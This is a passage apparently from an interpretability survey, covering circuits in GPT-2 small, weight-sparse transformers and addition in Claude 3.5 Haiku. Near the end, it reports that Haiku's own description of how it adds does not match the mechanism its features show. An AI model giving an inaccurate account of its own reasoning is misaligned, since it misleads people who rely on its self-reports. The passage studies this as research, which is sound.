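Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had become more active in writing the answer. Of the eight heads the researchers classed as backups, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the subject. The researchers suggested that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but did not test this.

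Backups are hard to find by studying the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results when components are measured individually in an intact model. Their method measures the effect of removing each head, both with the name movers present and with them absent, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the known backups no longer stood out.

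The negative name movers are active even when no heads have been removed. They attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, partly cancelling the name movers' effect. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the model's confidence and so limits its loss when it is wrong. The three-step algorithm requires neither backup nor negative heads, so even this standard example of a compact circuit contains redundant and opposing computations.

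### How the score depends on the test

The 87% score depends on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test on the same circuit with several reasonable variations:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Rises, with a median well above 100% |
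| Use activity from a single three-name sentence instead of an average | Falls |
| Ignore the token positions at which the circuit's heads operate | Falls |
| Calculate the averages from more three-name sentences | Rises |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Rises |

The last change matters because sentences differ in difficulty. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The totals are equal, which gives a score of 100%, but the scores for the individual sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the actual data, scores for individual sentences varied so widely that the average described few of them well. Scores were also higher for sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary") than for those that name the indirect object first.

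Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly determines which task a circuit is tested on. Setting a component's output to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include whatever produces that information. Mean ablation supplies the information, so the circuit doesn't have to produce it. They demonstrated the difference on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation, but not when the replacement values come from another input.

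### Changing the sentences

The three-step algorithm should fail if both names appear twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues tested sentences like this and found that the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. The algorithm does not explain why the model was still right in most cases.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the isolated circuit on such sentences, and on others in which "Mary" appears three times. The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain:

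| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The ablation test created the advantage. The original circuit includes a route to the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because "Mary" never repeated in the original sentences. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated, so the circuit detects only "John" as a duplicate. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to both repeated names.

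Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to find a circuit for the harder sentences. It contained the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more from the second "Mary". A third "Mary" added another 10 connections. The heads therefore generalise well, but the algorithm Wang and colleagues attributed to them was too simple. The choice between two repeated names seems to depend partly on their order, since head 2.2 attends more strongly to the name that came first.

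A circuit can also fail to reproduce the model's mistakes on ordinary sentences. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 26-head circuit chooses the same name as the model. Under mean ablation, it agreed on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Errors are rare in this task, so they hardly affect an average score. The gap remained when correct and incorrect answers with similar margins were compared, so it isn't fully explained by errors tending to be close decisions that small inaccuracies can reverse. In a separate test, restoring some of the omitted heads at particular positions raised agreement on errors from 14% to 75%, with little loss elsewhere. The original circuit therefore explains how the model usually succeeds but omits much of what causes its errors.

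The task may not have a single correct circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for subgraphs that perform the task on their own and penalised overlap between them. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either one. Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, unlike backups that become important only after damage.

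That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a subgraph can pass this test without working as the model does. The smallest subgraph the researchers found has three connections and is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 10.7, a negative name mover, and then to the output. With no input to its queries or keys, the head presumably attends equally to every token. It lowers the logits of the names it attends to, and "John" appears twice, so "Mary" ranks higher. When the researchers used another search method and required subgraphs to match the model's full output probabilities, the lowest overlap between any two rose from 6% to 34%. Some of the apparent variety therefore comes from testing only which name ranks higher.

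### Completing a range of years

The name circuit consists of attention heads, whereas attribution graphs mainly break down MLP layers. Year comparison is a better task for contrasting the two approaches because GPT-2 small relies heavily on its MLPs to do it. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured success as the total probability of the valid two-digit endings minus that of the invalid ones. The model scored 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%.

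Hanna and colleagues used path patching with counterpart sentences in which the start year ended in "01". They found seven attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 process it. Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the name circuit. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, while the one in layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mainly through the other three. When the rest of the model received the "01" input, this circuit scored 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. When the circuit received the "01" input instead, the score was −36.6%.

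The researchers also found that most of the 3,072 neurons in the layer 10 MLP had almost no effect on the task. No neuron could make the comparison alone, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the possible end years, and the correct pattern depends on the start year. Neurons that respond to different start years can produce the right pattern when their outputs are added. The ten most important neurons together gave a rough version of "greater than", and adding more made it sharper.

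The model's representations of years also form an ordered curve, but removing the directions that form it changed little. The curve therefore may not indicate a geometric method like the one for modular addition, where removing the relevant waves ruined the network's performance. Removing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' outputs still left a score of 64.7%.

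The same circuit handles some other prompts, recovering 88.9% of the model's performance on price ranges, for example. The model also uses the circuit where it should not, wrongly predicting a later year after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. It could be a lookup table that the model uses in the right kind of context and sometimes in the wrong kind.

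### The same task with transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied this task, using a transcoder for the MLP in layer 10. The strongest routes to its features passed through head 9.1, which Hanna and colleagues had also found. Dunefsky and colleagues then kept only the features or neurons whose activity varied most across 100 start years, and set the others to zero. When they kept fewer than 24 units of either kind, features performed better than an equal number of neurons. The most variable features respond to start years within a range and raise the logits of the years that follow. This suggests a simple version of the lookup table, with one entry per range instead of one per year.

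The features did not reproduce the MLP exactly. Including the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised all the years about equally. Even without that feature, the transcoder did not reach the original model's score.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the method of Ameisen and colleagues to the same model. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers selected the features with the most influence on the ten most likely outputs, then examined how each feature affected the output for about 100 start years.

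Some features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Others were very narrow. One affected the output only for start years from 6 to 14, mainly promoting endings from 10 to 30, and another only for start year 11. Some features had no obvious connection to the comparison. One promoted even endings after odd start years and was the sixth most influential for the output "20". It was also active in ordinary text before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five, and one promoted small numbers, which works against the task.

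| | Path patching | One-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Attention heads, MLPs and some neurons | Features for the MLP in layer 10 | Features for all 12 MLPs |
| Basis for choosing them | Effect on performance over many prompts | Variation in activity over 100 prompts | Influence on likely outputs for one prompt |
| Resulting account | Heads carry the start year and four MLPs favour later ones | A few features each cover a range of years | Broad and narrow number features, including some for even numbers and multiples of five |

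All three analyses concern the same network, so the differences in this table come from the methods, not from the model's size or training. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might remove some stray features and give a cleaner circuit. The measure of success also matters, because Hanna and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the valid years. A bias toward even numbers or multiples of five would barely affect their score, even if it changed which year the model predicted.

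Goodfire's features may therefore be real details that the earlier measure could not detect, or products of the transcoder. Goodfire calculated each feature's effect separately and did not intervene on the original model, so its analysis does not show which. For several features, the calculated effect also did not match the texts on which they were most active. For instance, the feature that promoted large numbers regardless of the start year was most active in ordinary text just before the later dates in a sequence.

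## Small transformers trained with mostly zero weights

GPT-2 small is a dense model, meaning that nearly all its weights are nonzero. Every neuron therefore connects to every channel of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the stream's vector. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get cleaner circuits by changing the model rather than the method of analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They aimed to reduce superposition, since a wide network with few connections has less scope to spread one concept over many neurons.

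### Training with few connections

The models follow the design of GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual channels. They were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. Training starts with a dense model and, after every update, keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can come back if a later update makes it large enough.

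The procedure also keeps only the largest quarter of activations at most points in the network. The one component that remains dense is a table that adjusts the logits based on the latest token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

### Extracting a circuit by pruning

In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, each node was a whole attention head. Gao and colleagues use much smaller nodes, such as a single neuron or a single channel of a head's query, key or value. In their circuits, each edge is one nonzero weight.

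They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by making this sum small:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta n$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the task, $n$ is the number of nodes kept, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per node. The algorithm fixes each removed node at its average activation over the training text. These averages give the circuit much less information about the task than the same-template averages that Wang and colleagues used. The algorithm looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

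### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for single marks. In one sparse model, 12 nodes and 9 edges are enough to do this almost perfectly. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes four steps:

1. The embedding writes single and double quotation marks to different residual channels.
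2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other indicates which kind it is.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the type to the last position, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

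| Token | Detector neuron (key) | Type neuron (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double mark | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single mark | Positive | Negative |

Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit also explains why the head attends to the opening mark. Gao and colleagues checked that the query carries no information by fixing it at a constant on all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the attention output.

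The circuit is not fully separate from the rest of the model. Its two neurons and its attention channels have 41 connections, and only 9 of them belong to the circuit. Some of these nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

### Counting brackets and tracking a variable

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends equally to every token and so averages an "open bracket" signal. If the average is high enough, a later head activates, and the model then closes two brackets.

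Because the circuit averages its signal over the context, the same number of open brackets gives a lower value in longer code. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the circuit closes two brackets when the average exceeds 0.07. In 20 tokens of code, one open bracket gives 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the circuit is correct in both cases. In 60 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.03, and the circuit closes one bracket instead of two. These numbers are invented, but the full model does fail on long nested lists in this way. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment cause the opposite error. Long lists also cause dense models of similar ability to close too few brackets, and Gao and colleagues had not studied those models when they predicted the failure.

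This circuit is harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. After removing some redundant components by hand, the researchers left out further parts with another 1,217 connections.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. A head copies the variable's name to the token that defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type. Induction heads in GPT-2 small use the same two-step method. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of these three tasks. They picked them because their circuits looked simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks are probably less simple.

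### Smaller circuits and what they cost

To measure the effect of sparsity, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the model depends on them. The tasks and pruning method were the same for both models, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a circuit's complexity depends partly on how the model was trained.

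For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, because training can select from more possible connections and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as a problem.

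Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to approach the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out a frontier model of this kind.

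### Do dense models compute the same way?

If sparse models can't replace dense ones, their value depends on how much they reveal about how dense models work. One reason to doubt that they reveal much is that networks trained on modular addition can reach perfect accuracy using different algorithms. A model with very few connections might well learn a method that a dense model would never use.

Gao and colleagues reply that the same tokens are hard to predict for sparse and dense models. The losses of a sparse and a dense model on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because a token can be hard to predict by any method. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence, because it results from a particular way of counting.

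They also tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. During training, some forward passes start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and the loss penalises any difference between their final predictions and the dense model's.

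The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, set the quote-type channel in the sparse model to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's probability of a colon rose less. The dense model therefore has directions for both properties that affect its output, though it could compute those properties by different steps than the sparse model does. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary and hope to bridge sparse models to large dense ones on narrow topics such as deception.

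### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A further objection concerns the sparse models themselves. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights on simple stories. Their circuits were smaller than a dense model's on two tasks, and less clearly so on a third. Drori then found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit the model does not use:

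- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which a sentence about a girl must continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". About 30 nodes gave over 95% accuracy, while choosing between "she" and "he" took about 10.
- In the original model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token, and worked only because the remaining value channels responded to nothing but names.
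- Some nodes changed their meaning. One indicated a question in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

Drori also pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit can predict the pronoun correctly by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those found only the rule that uses the second name.

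The final normalisation step may be partly responsible. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation scales it up more, and a minor contribution to the right answer can become decisive. Preventing this led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Most of Drori's circuits replace missing nodes with zero, while OpenAI's use averages. Drori suspects that averages would be more faithful, but circuits using them would need about 100 nodes just to choose a pronoun. Gao and colleagues also checked their three worked circuits by hand, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model. They accept that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of averages. Drori criticizes the pruning, not sparse training, but the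 16-fold difference also relies on pruning, and nobody has yet shown that it holds under a more faithful method.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had rules that reliably passed, as did 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training seems to make individual weights easier to interpret, though most still lack a reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

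### Cheaper ways to build in sparsity

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) simplifies a model by limiting how many neurons are active rather than how many weights are nonzero. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP but lets only 8 be active at a time. A language model given a description of a neuron predicted whether it would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, with a median of 12. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

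Because its true units are known, the model can also be used to test transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues measured how closely a transcoder's learned output vectors matched those of the real neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder scored 0.71 on average and a sparse autoencoder 0.47, so even the better tool recovered the model's sparse units imperfectly.

Attention can be made sparse after training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to attend to as few tokens as possible without predicting much worse. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links between tokens, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Copying a sequence of letters took 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2 and 61 in the original. Attribution graphs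 also became simpler, needing 3.4 times fewer heads to account for a typical edge. Much of the attention in a dense model may therefore be unnecessary. But fine-tuning changes the model, so these circuits may not be the ones the original used.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of an already trained model as the product of two sparse matrices. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with such products. After some fine-tuning, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model trained from scratch on over 100 times as much text. Both had about 68% fewer nonzero weights than the dense model, a much smaller reduction than OpenAI's 99.9%, so the comparison is little evidence about the sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, but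 replaced only one matrix.

Designers can also make a different part of the computation readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026) with a module between its last layer and its output that expresses each prediction as a sum of contributions. Some contributions come from concepts that people can understand, and the rest come from an unlabelled remainder. An automated pipeline compiled the library of over 33,000 concepts from documents. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, and the penalty for including the module did not grow with scale. The module provides a more limited kind of clarity, though, because it shows which concepts contributed to a word while the transformer that computes those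 concepts is still dense.

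## Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Sparse training simplifies circuits by changing the model, whereas Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku without changing it. Two-digit addition is the traced behaviour that researchers can check most thoroughly, because they can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

### What the features respond to

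Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with "95". They usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active, but this often misled them here. For example, one feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but they labelled it "the sum ends in 5" because of what came next in the texts where it was active.

They therefore plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums, on a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that depends on the total appears as a diagonal line or band, and one that depends on both last digits appears as regularly spaced points.

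The plots showed three main kinds of feature. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, lookup-table features respond when both numbers meet a condition, and sum features respond to the total. For 36 + 59, they form a path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit:

| Kind of feature | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Adding a number near 57 | Adding a number that ends in 9 |
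| Lookup table | A number near 36 plus one near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Sum | The total is near 92 | The total ends in 5 |

A third path of intermediate precision runs alongside these two. The paths combine in features for totals that end in 95, and then in the output.

A rough estimate is enough because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The method needs no separate step for carrying the 1, because the size estimate already includes the extra ten.

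Many features also affect the output directly. The "6 plus 9" feature raises the logits of numbers ending in 5, and the rough-size features raise those of numbers in the right range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the feature-to-feature connections that stay the same on every prompt. Most of these connections were hard to interpret across the whole transcoder, but they became much clearer when the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. For instance, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "7 plus 8" features as well as "6 plus 9" features, so the structure extends beyond 36 + 59.

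### Why addition needs a lookup step

The lookup-table features are necessary because a single feature cannot detect a total directly from the two numbers. A feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs. If it reads the numbers $x$ and $y$ directly, its pre-activation has the form

$$h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$$

where $u(x)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(y)$ is that of the second, and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

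$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides equal $u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c$.

Suppose a feature is meant to detect totals of 5. Its input must exceed the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so those two inputs sum to more than twice the threshold. Because each digit contributes separately, the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same sum, and at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. The feature is therefore also active for a total of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

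A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint by detecting only one combination. Suppose a first number ending in 6 contributes 1, a second number ending in 9 contributes 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature activates only when both conditions hold, because their sum of 2 exceeds the threshold and a single contribution of 1 does not. A later feature can detect totals ending in 5 by adding the outputs of several lookup-table features, any one of which is enough to activate it.

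### Suppressing parts of the graph

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time, with a factor of −1:

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| The first number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens and the model outputs 98 |
| The second number ends in 9 | The last-digit path weakens and the model outputs 91 |
| The rough size of either number | The rough-size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
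| The lookup table for "6 plus 9" | The model's predictions spread over a range of about 5 |
| The total ends in 95 | The predictions spread over a wider range |

When the researchers suppressed either last digit, the "near 92" feature stayed mostly intact and the answer stayed in the nineties, which supports the division into paths.

The exact answers are weaker evidence. Reversing a feature's activation removes the evidence for one digit without specifying another, so the graph predicts that the last digit will be unreliable but not what it will be. The output of 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. But suppressing the 9 would then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model outputs 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

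### Journal dates, tables and longer calculations

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in texts that contain no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one period began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the period would end at minute 45. In a financial table, the feature was active where a cost rose from $26,880 to $35,820, roughly 26 plus 9 in thousands of dollars.

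Lindsey and colleagues' most detailed example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. Five features from the simple arithmetic graphs also appear in the graph for this date, where they combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature affected the year mainly through later sum features, as in ordinary addition.

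The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. It completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for "4 + 5" promote the output "9" by default. Together with features that identify the type of expression, they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication. How the model recognises that a date or a table calls for addition is still unknown.

### The model's account of its method

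Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to explain how it got 95. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. However, the attribution graph for "95" in that conversation contained the same add, lookup-table and sum features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to separate learning processes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that add numbers developed because they improved its predictions. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it adds, even though the steps it described give the right answer.

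### The same method in a smaller model

Anthropic's 18-layer research model, 18L, has similar families of features, with the same overall structure. Its features are less precise than Haiku's, and it answers 98.6% of the sums correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the imprecision may explain the errors. 18L also does much better when "calc:" comes before the sum, a prefix Haiku doesn't need.

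Some of the difference in precision could come from the transcoders. Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as the largest one for 18L, and Ameisen and colleagues found in another test that larger transcoders tended to learn more specific features. In any case, parallel paths for size and last digit do not require a production model.

### A bag of heuristics

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic in language models into two camps. One holds that the models use an algorithm, and the other that they combine many heuristics, partial rules that narrow the answer without determining it.

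The best-known heuristic account is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. Using activation patching, the researchers found a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness score averaged 96%. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers were enough for each operation.

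Many of these neurons follow recognisable rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of a single number, such as being even. Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules by hand and used an automated test to match neurons to them. The test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

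To check that the neurons matter, the researchers set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on the problems the rule covers, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29%. The model still solved most of these problems, partly because several other rules also apply to each one. Removing neurons for many of a problem's applicable rules reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at earlier stages of training.

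Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail when too few rules covered a problem. Those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less in total, so the failures seem to come from weak or unreliable rules.

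Haiku's features resemble many of these heuristics, including rules for ranges and last digits. Ameisen and colleagues also show how the rules connect, with simple rules about the inputs feeding into more specific rules about the sum, so they call the result a "graph of heuristics".

### Numbers on a helix

The main algorithmic account begins with how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the residual stream represents a number $a$ approximately as a combination of nine quantities:

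$$a, \quad \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period $T$ places the number on a circle that repeats every $T$ steps, while another quantity rises steadily with the number. A circle combined with a steady rise forms a helix, so the whole representation is called a generalized helix.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses a helix to represent numbers when it adds. The test gives the model a sum with the wrong first number and patches in a representation of the right one. Patching in the model's actual representation raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34, and patching in the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions with the most variation in the model's activity raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore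 preserves most of what the model uses for addition. It did less well than the nine directions on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the model probably also represents numbers in other ways.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers with a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. In GPT-J, the process has three main stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position.
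2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the total.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

They also fitted the inputs of the most important neurons with waves of these four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

The second stage is the weak point because Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that the MLPs turn two helices into a third, but could not isolate the calculation. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as the Clock does. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one method among several, partly because the helix for the total had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. A lookup table could also connect the input and output helices, so finding both does not show that the model adds angles.

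### How both accounts could describe one computation

The two accounts divide the problem similarly. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, while the steady rise and the circle with a period of 100 give the rough size. Suppose the correct total is 95, and each of the four circles scores a candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from 95. With equal weights, the scores are:

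| Candidate | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3 | 1 | **4** |
| 94 or 96 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 3 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 45 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The short periods rule out 94 and 96 but cannot distinguish 95 from 85 or 45. The long period separates 95 from 45 but only weakly separates 95 from 85. Haiku's two main paths divide the problem in the same way, as one computes that the answer ends in 5 and the other that it is near 92.

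The individual rules can also come from waves. A neuron whose input is a wave with a period of 10 and which has a high threshold is active only near the peaks. If the peaks are at totals ending in 5, the neuron might be active for totals ending in 4, 5 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit it with a wave.

Some features in Haiku have no simple description as waves. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, and another that promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. Some of the less important features are roughly periodic but hard to interpret, and may be artefacts of the transcoder splitting a smooth wave into separate features.

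*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses heuristics to describe how models compare measurements in different units. It treats them as a simplified, high-level account that does not uniquely identify the mechanism. A set of rules may therefore likewise predict a model's answers well without showing how the model implements them.

### Neurons that fit both accounts

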